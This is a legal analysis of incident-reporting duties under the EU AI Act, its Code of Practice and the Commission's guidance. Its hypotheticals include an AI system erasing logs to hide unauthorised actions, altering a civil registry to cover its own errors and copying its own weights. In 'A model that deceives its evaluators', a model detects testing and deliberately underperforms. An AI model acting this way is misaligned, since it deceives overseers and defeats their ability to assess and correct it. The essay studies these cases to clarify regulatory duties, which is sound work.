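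Articles 12 and 15 don't mention fundamental rights. But the logs under Article 12 must help identify situations in which a system presents a risk, and the Act defines such risks to include risks to fundamental rights. The fifth recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, also allows other product laws to replace some of the Act's requirements if they protect "health, safety or fundamental rights" equally well. The legislator evidently thinks that individual requirements of the Act can protect these interests.

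One difficulty is that these rules govern design. Article 14 requires that the system's design allow effective oversight "as appropriate and proportionate", not that no overseer will ever be misled. A well-designed system may therefore mislead someone once without any breach. If the design was deficient, the provider was usually in breach from the day it sold the system. In that case the deception exposed the breach but did not lead to it, because the breach came first.

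This objection has a gap, because some of the Act's obligations continue after the sale. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. A system that erases its logs to hide an unauthorised action could therefore cause a new infringement. (The deployer might answer that the logs were no longer under its control.)

The structure of the Act is a bigger obstacle. When a market surveillance authority receives a report about the fundamental-rights outcome, Article 73(7) requires it to inform the bodies that enforce fundamental-rights law, such as equality bodies and data-protection authorities. That makes sense if those bodies enforce the infringed obligation, but they don't enforce the rules on logging or oversight, which are the market surveillance authority's own job. Recital 36 of the Omnibus makes the same distinction between bodies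 that enforce "Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" and the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the AI Act. The recital is from 2026 and concerns cooperation between authorities, so it can't settle what the legislator meant in 2024, but the quoted phrase is almost identical to the one in outcome (c).

The partial exemptions are even harder to reconcile with the wide version. Providers of medical devices report only the fundamental-rights outcome, (c), under the Act, because device law already deals with harm to health. Suppose a diagnostic system is less accurate than Article 15 requires, and a patient suffers as a result. If a breach of Article 15 counted as outcome (c), the provider would have to report the case under the AI Act, and the exemption would cover almost nothing.

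So the wide version probably fails. The same reasoning weakens Article 86 as a basis for outcome (c), because it is also part of the AI Act, although an individual right looks more like fundamental-rights law than a logging specification does. The case of the false explanation doesn't depend on Article 86, because it can rest on the GDPR, a separate law with its own enforcement bodies.

### The Commission's threshold

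The Commission's draft guidance would exclude the false explanation for a different reason. In paragraph 24, the Commission acknowledges that outcome (c) lacks the word "serious" but argues that the phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights" should be read narrowly, because Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. Paragraph 26 limits reporting to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale".

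A single false letter to one applicant does not affect people on a large scale. If the same system sent false explanations to 40,000 applicants, the scale would be large enough, and the dispute would be over whether a false reason for a correct refusal interferes significantly with anyone's rights. The bank would argue that nobody lost a loan. A data-protection authority would answer that 40,000 people had been unable to check how the bank used their data, which the right of access is meant to let them do. The Commission's three examples are excluding job applicants by ethnicity or gender, excluding borrowers by name or neighbourhood, and frequently misidentifying people of different ethnic backgrounds. They do not settle the dispute, because in all of them the system treats a whole group worse.

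The Commission has a respectable argument from context that guidance can add a threshold like this. The defined term is "serious incident", the other listed outcomes are all grave, and a court may doubt that the legislator wanted a report about every late reply to an access request. The Commission also wants to align with the OECD wherever possible, and the OECD's definition of a serious incident requires a serious breach.

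But paragraph 24 is circular. The definition determines whether an event is a "serious incident", and it includes outcome (c) without a threshold. The Commission takes the word "serious" from the defined term and reads it into outcome (c), the only listed outcome where the legislator left it out. The drafting history does not support this reading either, since the Commission's own 2021 proposal had no test of seriousness for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

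The phrase "intended to protect fundamental rights", which the Commission reads narrowly, identifies which obligations count. A narrow reading would shorten the list of laws, for example by excluding Articles 12, 14 and 15 of the Act, but it can't determine how many people an infringement must affect. The Commission has good textual support for rejecting the wide version described in the previous section, but it uses that support to justify a threshold of scale.

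The number of people affected is a strange measure of seriousness. A single death is reportable under outcome (a). Under the Commission's test, however, a system whose blatant racial discrimination caused one person to lose her home would not produce outcome (c), because only one person was affected. Even the OECD's definition requires only a serious breach and does not mention scale. A threshold based on gravity would be easier to defend and would still exclude most harmless false explanations.

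The Commission's formal power is limited too. Article 73(7) requires it to issue guidance "to facilitate compliance" with the reporting duty, but does not empower it to change what providers must report. When the legislator thought the Act's definition of a "safety component" was too broad, it amended the definition through the Omnibus, but it did not add "serious" to outcome (c). A court could still adopt a threshold in its own interpretation of the Act, but it would need better reasons than those in paragraph 24.

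Commentators read the draft differently. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, calls the threshold high and presents it as a clarification that "not every breach is reportable". A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* also reports the threshold as part of the clarification of key terms. Latham & Watkins, by contrast, sees signs that the Commission "envisions a broad scope", citing, among other examples, a loan denial based on a flawed AI assessment.

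In that example, from paragraph 13 of the draft, a credit-scoring system wrongly flags one person as unreliable. Taken alone, the example suggests that a single wrong refusal can be a serious incident. The Commission uses it to illustrate indirect causation, so the Commission may have assumed that the other conditions were met. But a provider could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about the same refusal from paragraphs 13 and 26.

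Some respondents to the consultation think the draft covers too little, though for other reasons. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that it concentrates on single systems and single occurrences, so it misses harm that accumulates. They do not discuss paragraph 26, but their objection exposes a problem with it. If 200 banks use the same credit-scoring system and each sends a few false letters a week, no bank has a large-scale infringement, but the provider may have one across all its customers. The Commission does not explain whether providers should add such cases together. Without a rule on this, providers cannot apply the threshold to the small, repeated deceptions that a widely sold system could produce.

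For now, a provider that follows the Commission's draft guidance would not report the single false letter, but one that follows the text of the Act probably would. The Act has more legal authority than the guidance, although a regulator would look unreasonable if it fined a company for relying on the Commission's own guidance.

### Damage to property, data and the environment

Conduct that injures no one can also produce outcome (d), which covers serious harm to property. Under paragraph 27 of the draft guidance, damage is serious if the property can no longer be used for its intended purpose. The amount of damage, the repair cost and the loss of value should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price, but they are "not decisive", so exceeding that minimum isn't enough.

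For a server that cost €20,000, the minimum is €1,000. If a high-risk AI system pursuing a goal that nobody authorised wipes the server's disk, and a technician spends a day restoring it for €1,500, the cost is above the minimum. But the server works again the next day, and the Commission also wants providers to consider whether the property can be restored, which suggests that the harm is not serious. If the system instead corrupts the firmware so badly that the server never starts again, the harm is serious on the Commission's test. The drawback of a percentage is that it sets no lower limit in euros, so a ruined €300 printer, which has also lost its use and all its value, could count as serious harm. A footnote elsewhere in the draft says that seriousness should generally depend on the scale and monetary value of the harm, which would exclude the printer but is hard to reconcile with "not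 decisive".

It is less clear whether data counts as property. The Commission's test relies on a purchase price, which a customer database built in-house does not have. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, also adopted in 2024, lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property. This suggests that "property" alone does not include data. Even if data did count as property, an AI system that copied passwords from a working computer would not produce outcome (d), because the computer and the passwords would remain usable.

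The environmental half of outcome (d) covers harm to species, habitats, air, soil and water, so it can apply when no person is hurt. The Commission refers to the Environmental Crime Directive for the relevant factors, which are the original condition of the environment and the duration, extent and reversibility of the damage. The directive also uses these factors to assess *likely* damage, but outcome (d) refers only to harm. If a system at a chemical plant falsifies its waste water readings, a discharge concealed by those readings may be environmental harm, but the false readings themselves are not.

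Corrupted data matters most under outcome (b), the disruption of critical infrastructure. Paragraph 19 of the draft guidance gives as examples of a serious disruption the destruction of key infrastructure, "disruption in social and economic activities", and a disruption that might result in an imminent threat to life or physical safety. On the Commission's reading, then, a disruption can be serious even if nobody is in danger. Taylor Wessing's summary mentions only the threat to life or safety, which makes the test look stricter than it is.

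The disruption must also be irreversible. Most of the signs in paragraph 21 are physical, such as contaminated soil, a power substation that would take years to replace, or a lost satellite. But the list also includes lost or corrupted essential records that nobody can reliably restore, such as those in a civil registry or a hospital's patient files.

Suppose a software firm supplies a government with a system that assesses benefit claims and can edit a national civil registry. The system alters entries so that its earlier assessments appear correct, and the backups copy the altered entries before anyone notices. No claimant has lost a payment yet. If the registry counts as critical infrastructure and officials can't reconstruct the original entries, the damage is irreversible under the Commission's test. It is less obvious that there has been a *disruption*, because the registry still returns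 results, though some are false. The firm could argue that the registry continued to operate normally.

That argument gets weaker once the officials find out. They will probably have to suspend part of the registry while they work out which entries they can trust, and a suspension is clearly a disruption. The reporting period starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so the earlier uncertainty may make little difference in practice. The firm would have two days to report a serious incident, even though nobody had been hurt.

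## Whether the duty reaches further for general-purpose AI models

Article 73 does not apply until December 2027, but Article 55(1)(c) already imposes a reporting duty on providers whose general-purpose models present systemic risk. They must tell the AI Office about "serious incidents" and, as appropriate, inform national authorities too. Their reports must also cover possible corrective measures.

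Article 55 does not define a serious incident. The definition in Article 3(49) doesn't quite fit, because it covers an incident or malfunctioning "of an AI system", and a model is only one component of a system. The Commission acknowledges in paragraph 50 of its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* that Article 3(49) defines the term "only in relation to AI systems". The draft does not resolve the problem. It restates the duty on models (paragraph 49), places that duty outside the guidance (paragraph 4), and refers providers to the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 and the voluntary Code of Practice (paragraph 50).

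The gap hardly matters in everyday use, because people reach a model through a system such as a chatbot, and an incident involving the system usually involves the model too. It matters more when a company is testing a model that no customer can use yet.

### Two ways to fill the gap

The simplest solution is to replace "AI system" with "model" in the definition and keep the four listed outcomes. A term should normally mean the same thing throughout a law, and the legislature could have written a different threshold for models if it wanted one. Recital 115 of the Act also refers to the development or use of a model that "causes" a serious incident, and doesn't mention a model that might cause one. On this reading, a model provider has nothing to report until someone dies, infrastructure fails, or another listed outcome occurs.

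The alternative is to read the term in light of systemic risk. Article 55 applies only to models that present such a risk, and its other duties are to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and keep the model secure. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most advanced models that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale.

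This could make the duty wider, since Article 3(49) mentions neither public security nor society as a whole, but it could also make it narrower. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient a wrong dose and the patient dies, but any older, weaker model would have made the same mistake. The death has little to do with the capabilities that put the model in the Act's top class, so a provider could argue that no systemic risk had materialised, even though the death would count under the four outcomes.

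The words "reasonably foreseeable" come from the definition of systemic risk, and a risk concerns what may happen, so they are weak support for requiring providers to report near misses. If the same words defined an incident, a provider would have to report a dangerous capability as soon as it discovered one, even if the model had never used it. The definition of systemic risk is more useful for deciding which kinds of result should count as incidents than for arguing that no result is needed.

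### What the Commission added in July 2025

The Commission combined the two approaches. In paragraph 103 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it applies the four outcomes of Article 3(49) to any incident or malfunctioning of a general-purpose model, and keeps the words "directly or indirectly leads to". It also takes the view that the duty covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Its examples are cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's parameters, including self-exfiltration. (The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.)

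Paragraph 103 extends the reporting duty beyond the four outcomes. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet used them. Nobody has been hurt, and the original weights still work, so it is hard to find serious harm to property. If providers had to report only the four outcomes, this provider could wait to see whether the thief does any damage, but under paragraph 103 it must report the theft itself.

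The Commission justifies the addition by the "possible implications" of such breaches for the provider's other duties under Article 55(1) to assess and mitigate systemic risks (point (b)) and to protect the model against cyberattacks (point (d)). This makes sense for stolen weights, because the provider can no longer monitor the use of the stolen copy or withdraw it, so the provider's earlier risk assessment may be worthless.

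It is less clear whether the breach must be against the model or can also be carried out by it. The reference to point (d) suggests the narrower reading, because that duty is about protecting the model and its infrastructure. But point (b) covers the risks a model creates for others, and a break-in by a model is naturally "related to the model". The wider reading seems right, and it would cover events like the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office.

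A court may accept this extension more readily than the Commission's large-scale threshold for fundamental-rights infringements, because the Act has no definition that clearly applies to models and someone has to supply one. The threshold doesn't apply to models, because the draft guidance that contains it doesn't cover them. As the guidelines stand, a model provider would report an infringement of any scale under outcome (c).

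### Five days for a cybersecurity breach

The Code of Practice includes the same extra category by setting a deadline for it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that companies can sign to show that they comply with Article 55. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces all ten commitments, and the ninth concerns serious incidents.

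Measure 9.3 sets four deadlines for the first report, depending on what the model's involvement led to. The deadlines of two, 10 and 15 days together cover the four outcomes in Article 3(49). The five-day deadline covers an outcome that is not in Article 3(49), "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks".

A signatory that wanted a narrow duty could argue that this measure only sets deadlines. Its heading is "Reporting timelines", and it belongs to a commitment that covers only serious incidents. Under the Code's glossary, where the Code uses a term defined in Article 3 of the Act, the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. On this reading, the five-day limit applies only when a breach also leads to a listed outcome, but it would still shorten some deadlines. If attackers stole a model and used it to expose patients'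 records in violation of data-protection law, the provider would have five days to report instead of 15. The Commission reads the two-day limit for widespread infringements in Article 73(3) the same way.

But the other items in Measure 9.3 are all outcomes, and the breach is listed with them as another. The signatory's point about the glossary is also weaker than it looks. The Act's definition prevails for terms that Article 3 defines, but Article 3 defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and this chapter of the Code is for models. The rule therefore leaves models without a definition, which is the gap the Code is supposed to help close. According to the Code's recitals, signatories should also interpret the chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act, and the Commission published its guidelines eight days after the Code.

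The duty is therefore probably wider for signatories. The main basis for this conclusion is paragraph 103 of the guidelines, since the deadline alone would be weak support.

Neither text defines a *serious* cybersecurity breach. Under the Code's glossary, however, items listed after "including" are the minimum a term covers, which suggests that exfiltration of weights always counts as serious. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor, so it can happen without anything leaving the company's premises. Read literally, the definition even covers a coding agent moving the weights to a new server on an engineer's instructions, which is not a breach in the ordinary sense.

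The required contents of an incident report give the timetable reading a little support. Measure 9.2 requires the report to include "the resulting harm and the victim or affected group", which is an odd requirement when someone has copied a model's weights but not used them. But the provider could name itself as the victim, and signatories need only answer to the best of their knowledge, so this is a weak reason to exclude such a breach.

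The Commission's reporting form helps a company that has decided to report, but it cannot extend the duty in Article 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates the form to 4 November 2025 and describes fields that follow the information required under Commitment 9. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission said the form would promote consistent reporting and help providers keep the Code's commitments.

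### Near misses in the Code

Unlike Article 3(49), the Code mentions near misses. Its glossary defines one as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The term appears in four measures, which refer to two documents. The Framework is a company's general policy for managing systemic risks. In the Model Report, the company explains to the AI Office why it considers a particular model's systemic risks acceptable.

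| Provision | What a signatory does about a near miss | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.3 | Reassesses its Framework, if the near miss is likely to indicate unacceptable risks | The new Framework, if the company changes it |
| Measure 2.1 | Takes it into account when identifying systemic risks | No separate report |
| Measure 7.6 | Updates the Model Report, if the case for accepting the risks no longer holds up | The updated Model Report, with a list of changes and reasons |
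| Measure 9.2, point 9 | Includes it in the account of a connected serious incident | Data on the near miss, within the report on that incident |

Commitment 9 therefore does not require a signatory to report a near miss by itself. Point 9 of Measure 9.2 calls for patterns that the signatory found while monitoring a model on the market and can reasonably connect to a serious incident, "such as individual or aggregate data on near misses". The first report has to cover only points 1 to 7, so data on near misses may not reach the AI Office until a later update or the final report, which is due within 60 days after the signatory resolves the incident.

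It is less clear whether a signatory must keep a record of near misses unconnected to any serious incident. Measure 2.1 refers to information about "serious incidents and near misses (pursuant to Commitment 9)", which suggests that Commitment 9 requires companies to collect both, but the commitment mentions near misses only in Measure 9.2. Measure 3.5, on monitoring models after release, doesn't use the term, but it lists "(serious) incident reporting forms" among its examples of monitoring methods, and the brackets suggest that lesser incidents are worth collecting too.

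The recitals are more helpful. In them, signatories recognise that information about the lead-up to a serious incident may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of the incident, so they need to document it beforehand. A company can hardly do this, or take near misses into account under Measure 2.1, without keeping some record of near misses. The same recital states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares this principle to data-breach notification under the GDPR but leaves open whether it will hold in practice.

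Measure 7.6 comes closest to a duty to report near misses. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One listed example of such grounds is that near misses involving the model or a similar model "have occurred". This more plausibly means near misses bad enough to cast doubt on the justification, as Measure 1.3 requires for the Framework, although the literal wording covers any near miss.

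The reference to similar models means a company may have to revise its own report because of a competitor's near miss, if it knows enough to assume the two models have materially similar capabilities and tendencies. The AI Office could then receive several documents about one event that caused no harm. Under Measure 7.6, the company should finish the update "within a reasonable amount of time", rather than by a fixed deadline like those for serious incidents, and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving it internally.

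### A model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose a company is testing a new version of a model that it already sells. The model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately fails questions about writing malware, so the evaluators record it as harmless. A week later, while the new version is still unreleased, a researcher reads the model's written reasoning and discovers that it failed on purpose.

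The Code's glossary describes this conduct almost exactly in its definition of deception, which includes "a model's detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". The Code also lists deception as a possible source of loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Loss of control is one of the Code's four specified systemic risks. Signatories must use evaluation methods that minimise the risk of such deception.

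The false test results are still not a serious incident, because no listed outcome has occurred and failing questions on purpose does not breach anyone's cybersecurity. The laboratory setting does not itself exclude them under these texts, because the Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of its main training run and Commitment 9 applies throughout the lifecycle. The Act's exemption for testing before release could still exclude the case. If the model had also copied its own weights to another server during the test, the company would have had five days to report that, even if both servers were in the same building.

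If evaluators plant a dummy file labelled as the model's weights and the model copies it, there is no exfiltration to report, because the model has not accessed any real weights. This is a strange result, since the attempt reveals just as much about the model as copying the real weights would.

In paragraph 103, the Commission relies on "possible implications" for the duty to assess systemic risks only when discussing cybersecurity breaches, and in the next sentence it returns to the four outcomes for everything else. A regulator who wanted a report on the false test results could borrow this reasoning, since false results surely have such implications, perhaps more than many break-ins do. But the reasoning would then also cover almost any serious flaw that a company finds in a model or its tests.

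It is debatable whether the deception is even a near miss. If the company was about to release the new version because of the false results, the researcher may have prevented a criminal from later using it to attack a hospital. That is a long chain of events, and the Code does not specify how close a serious incident must have come to happening to count as a near miss.

A signatory's duty to tell the AI Office does not depend on the answer. If the version on sale might have cheated in the same way, the company has reason to think its risk assessment is "materially inaccurate", which is a separate ground for updating the Model Report under Measure 7.6. If only the new version is affected, the company must cover the problem in a Model Report by the time it releases that version. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five random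 samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also include any full record of the model's actions that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the researcher's discovery would surely qualify.

If the company scraps the new version and reasonably concludes that the one on sale is unaffected, the AI Office may hear nothing. The European Commission expects "proactive reporting" from providers of these models and encourages informal cooperation during training. But it treats both as separate from the duty to report serious incidents, so failing to meet these expectations would be a weak basis for a fine under Article 55(1)(c).

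### What binds signatories and what binds everyone

Article 55(1)(c) binds every provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, whether or not it has signed the Code. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before the duty took effect. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching it, up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems. The Code's Safety and Security chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these rules.

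Like the draft guidance, the July 2025 guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them. A provider that doesn't report stolen weights because Article 3(49) doesn't mention them is therefore relying on the Court to disagree with the Commission.

The Code's provisions on near misses apply only to companies that have signed the Safety and Security chapter. For these companies, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they keep their commitments, and it may reduce a fine if they do. Keeping the commitments is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as Samwald and colleagues acknowledge in the Code's objectives. A signatory that ignores a near miss breaks a commitment, but the Commission can fine it for that only if the same failure also breaches the Act. The most likely basis for a fine is Article 55(1)(b), the duty to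 assess and mitigate systemic risks.

A company that has not signed the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies. The European Commission says such a company should submit, among other documents, a report on how it intends to do so. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing the company's own measures with those in the Code, and warns that the company may face more requests for information. This puts some pressure on the company to deal with near misses in a similar way, but it does not make the Code's measures legally binding.

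The Commission can approve a code of practice through an implementing act under Article 56(6), which would give the code general validity across the EU. Without such an act, a company that has not signed the Code and catches its model deceiving evaluators must still assess the risk under Article 55(1)(b), but it has to tell the AI Office about the deception only if asked.

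## What "directly or indirectly leads to" requires

A provider that has found a listed outcome must still link it to its AI system, but the Act contains no test for doing so. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that industry has widely criticised them. The Commission tries to clarify causation in two short paragraphs of its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*.

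Under paragraph 13, an incident or malfunctioning is causal if, "without it, the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred". This is the but-for test. The Commission then adds in brackets that it is enough if the harm was "reasonably likely respectively more probable not to have occurred". That makes three versions:

- **Strict:** the harm would not have occurred without the fault.
- **"More probable":** it is more likely than not, so above 50%, that the harm would not have occurred without the fault.
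- **"Reasonably likely":** some lower probability is enough, but the Commission doesn't indicate how low.

"Respectively" may be a literal translation of the German *beziehungsweise*, which can also mean "or rather". If so, the Commission meant "more probable" to replace "reasonably likely", and there are only two versions.

German criminal courts also use a formula with a counterpart to the phrase "in its concrete form". The phrase rules out the argument that the harm would have come sooner or later anyway. If a wrong dose kills a terminally ill patient in March, the dose caused that death even if the patient would otherwise have died in June.

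The word "it" in "without it" refers to the incident or malfunctioning, so the comparison is with a system that works properly, not with having no system. Suppose an AI system misses a tumour that a radiologist working alone would also have missed. The patient is no worse off than without the system, but a working system would have found the tumour, so the malfunctioning is causal on the Commission's test. Article 73(2) is less clear, because it refers to a link between "the AI system" and the serious incident. A provider could use that wording to argue for the comparison with no system, but then even a serious fault would not have to be reported if people would have done just as badly without the product.

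Causation can also be indirect, even when a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) uses a looser test than the Commission's draft, saying that an output can trigger a report if it "contributes to the harm via a human decision". But an output can contribute to a harm without being a but-for cause of it. If a loan officer weighs a faulty score along with nine other factors and would have refused the loan without it, the score contributed to the refusal but did not cause it in the Commission's sense. A company that follows Freshfields will therefore report more than the draft requires, which is safer than reporting too little.

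### The Commission's four examples

Paragraph 13 gives four examples of indirect causation. All of them illustrate a causal chain, but only the recruitment example clearly describes a reportable serious incident.

In the first case, an AI system's reading of a medical image misleads a physician, and Article 73(10) usually exempts the resulting harm to health from reporting. If the software is not a medical device, it probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III does not list image analysis. Either way, the provider has nothing to report under Article 73 unless the patient's fundamental rights were also infringed.

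In another of the Commission's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. This example could apply in more cases, since Annex III lists triage systems for emergency care, and some of those may not be medical devices. But it ends with the missed diagnosis, which is not a listed outcome, before any harm to the patient. If a second doctor finds the condition the next morning and the patient is no worse, there is no serious incident.

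The refused loan has a similar gap. One refusal is not a large-scale infringement, which the Commission requires elsewhere in the draft, and it may not be an infringement at all. If the system flagged the applicant as unreliable because it confused her with another customer, it may have breached the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, but if it only predicted badly, it may have breached nothing. The refusal isn't harm to property either, because she lost a chance to borrow rather than something she owned. In paragraph 62, the Commission describes a loan case that does meet its threshold, in which a model uses postcodes and produces "systemic loan rejections" for people from mostly minority neighbourhoods.

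In the recruitment example, a system discards highly qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer pursues only the applications that pass. The example is sound, since no exemption seems to apply and the Commission lists nearly the same facts among its examples of reportable infringements. But it is a strange example of *indirect* causation, because no human ever decides about the discarded CVs.

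Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) bases its broad reading of the reporting duty on the medical, loan and recruitment examples. These examples support a broad view of causation, but they are poor evidence about the duty as a whole, because whether a provider must report also depends on the exemptions and thresholds.

### What the provider does not yet know

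Providers rarely have the full facts within 15 days, and it helps to separate the doubts that remain, which people often treat as one. For example, a software firm with no other reporting duty might sell an AI system that controls the pumps at a waterworks. The pumps are specialised equipment that would take years to replace.

| What the firm does not know | At the waterworks | Text that relaxes the requirement | Must it report now? |
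|---|---|---|---|
| Whether its system caused the harm | The pumps are beyond repair, but a power surge may have destroyed them | Article 73(2): "reasonable likelihood of such a link" | Yes, if the link is reasonably likely |
| Whether the harm is grave enough | The system has stopped the pumps, and engineers can't yet tell whether they are repairable | Paragraph 22 of the draft: send an initial report | Yes, on the Commission's view |
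| Whether harm will occur at all | The system sent commands that would have wrecked the pumps, and an operator blocked them | None | No |

The answer would still be no if the faulty software were running again and might send the same commands. That would be a continuing danger as well as a near miss, but Article 3(49) covers neither.

Under the Act, a probability matters only if it concerns the cause of something that has happened. Because the pumps did not fail, the firm would not have to report, even if it were 90% sure that its system would have destroyed them had the operator been at lunch. If the pumps had failed and the firm thought it 40% likely that its system was responsible, it might well have to report. This can look perverse because the first percentage is higher, but the two percentages measure different things.

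#### Doubt about the cause

In the text that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the rule on *when* to report uses the words "reasonable likelihood". In paragraph 13, the Commission makes likelihood part of the definition itself, so an event that is "likely to be causal" can already be a serious incident.

The difference between the wording of Article 3(49) and the Commission's version usually doesn't matter, because the provider reports either way. It could matter if a provider didn't report a likely link that investigators later disproved. The provider can argue that it broke no rule, because Article 73(1) requires it to report serious incidents and, as Article 3(49) is worded, there wasn't one. Under the Commission's version, it should have reported. A regulator would presumably prefer that version, since a provider shouldn't be able to ignore strong evidence and hope that it turns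 out to be wrong.

Nobody has defined "reasonable likelihood", but the EU has used a stricter standard elsewhere. The Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, requires manufacturers to report severe incidents once they are aware of them. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the Commission's July 2026 guidance treats a manufacturer as aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment. Likelihood is a lower standard than certainty, so an AI provider should probably report on weaker evidence about the cause than a manufacturer needs about the incident itself.

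Article 73(4) sets a lower threshold after a death, requiring the report as soon as the provider or deployer "suspects" a causal relationship. If a triage system ranks a patient too low and he falls into a coma, the provider must report once it is reasonably likely that the ranking caused the coma. If he dies, the provider must report once it suspects that the ranking caused his death. The paragraph applies only "in the event of the death of a person", and the suspicion must be about what caused that death, so a provider that suspects its system will kill someone has no duty under it.

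The Commission's draft repeats the 10-day limit for deaths without mentioning suspicion, which could mislead a provider that relies on the draft alone. According to act legal, the reporting form for general-purpose AI models refers to a "reasonable suspicion" of a causal link for disruptions of critical infrastructure as well as for deaths. The Act has no such wording for infrastructure.

#### Doubt about how grave the harm is

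The Act does not relax the requirement that harm be serious or irreversible. Article 73(5) comes closest, but it only permits an incomplete report. In paragraph 22, the Commission goes further and expects such a report, both when details are missing and when it is unclear whether the event meets the definition.

This is a sensible rule for infrastructure, because two days is too short to find out whether a transformer is repairable. The Commission offers nothing as specific for the other outcomes. A technician may need three weeks to find out whether a damaged machine can be repaired, and the draft does not specify whether the provider should report on day 15 or wait. By analogy with the infrastructure rule, it should report on day 15. But paragraph 22 only interprets a deadline, and the wording of the Act supports a provider that waits for the technician.

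### Forty rejected candidates

A numerical example shows how the versions of the but-for test differ. Suppose a recruitment system biased against one ethnic group rejects 40 applicants from that group, and a corrected version would have rejected 30 of them. The bias therefore caused 10 of the rejections, but nobody can tell which 10 because the employer has deleted the CVs.

For any one of the 40, the chance that the bias made the difference is 10 in 40, or 25%.

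| Version of the test | Applied to each candidate | Applied to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Nobody can prove it for any named person | Met: 10 rejections would not have occurred |
| "More probable" | Fails 40 times, because 25% is below 50% | Met |
| "Reasonably likely" | Perhaps met 40 times, although the bias changed nothing for 30 people | Met |

So a provider that applies the "more probable" version to each candidate separately concludes that the bias caused no rejections, when it certainly caused 10. The error grows with the number of ordinary rejections. If there are 30, the bias must cause more than 30 additional rejections before it is the more probable cause of any single one. If it causes exactly 30, the chance that it caused any given one of the 60 rejections is exactly 50%, and a provider could ignore 30 cases of discrimination.

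Article 73(2) requires a likely causal link between the system and the serious incident, not each victim, so the provider should apply the test to the victims as a group. Courts awarding damages assess causation for each person separately because they need to know whom to pay, but a report under Article 73 doesn't compensate anyone.

The answer is even simpler for discrimination, because an employer can infringe equal-treatment law without depriving anyone of a job. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted that applicants who would not have been hired even without discrimination could still claim compensation for sex discrimination, although national law could cap it at three months' salary. On that view, the 25% is irrelevant, and the employer may have infringed the rights of all 40.

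This shortcut does not work for physical harm. Suppose 40 emergency patients die after a faulty triage system ranks them. The listed outcome is death, so it matters that 30 of them would have died even with a correct ranking. Again, nobody may ever be able to name the other 10, but the provider must still report because it has far more than a suspicion that its system caused some of the deaths.

Real providers will not know that the right number is exactly 30, but they will have something like a past rejection rate. If 100 people from the group applied and the usual rate is 30%, chance alone would produce 40 or more rejections only about 2% of the time. Together with a weighting that could explain the difference, such a result seems to amount to a reasonable likelihood, though it doesn't prove bias or mean that bias is 98% likely. The rejections have occurred and only the reason for them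 is uncertain, so this case belongs with the destroyed pumps and not with the near miss, even if the provider objects that it does not yet know whether there has been any infringement, and therefore any harm.

Whether 10 or 40 people are enough for the Commission's large-scale threshold is a separate question. A provider that sold the same system to 500 employers, with similar results at each, would have about 5,000 discriminatory rejections to consider.

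### Two sufficient causes

The but-for test fails when two simultaneous events would each have caused the harm alone, a well-known weakness that the Commission does not address. Suppose the AI system at the waterworks orders the pumps to run dry just as a worker closes the wrong valve, and either mistake alone would have destroyed the pumps. The pumps would still have been ruined without the AI system's command, so the command is not a but-for cause. The same is true of the worker's mistake, so under the strict test neither mistake counts as a cause of the damage.

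The words "in its concrete form" help only if the two mistakes would have had different results, for instance if the valve alone would have destroyed the pumps an hour later. If the results would have been the same, the provider does not have to report because of a coincidence unrelated to its system.

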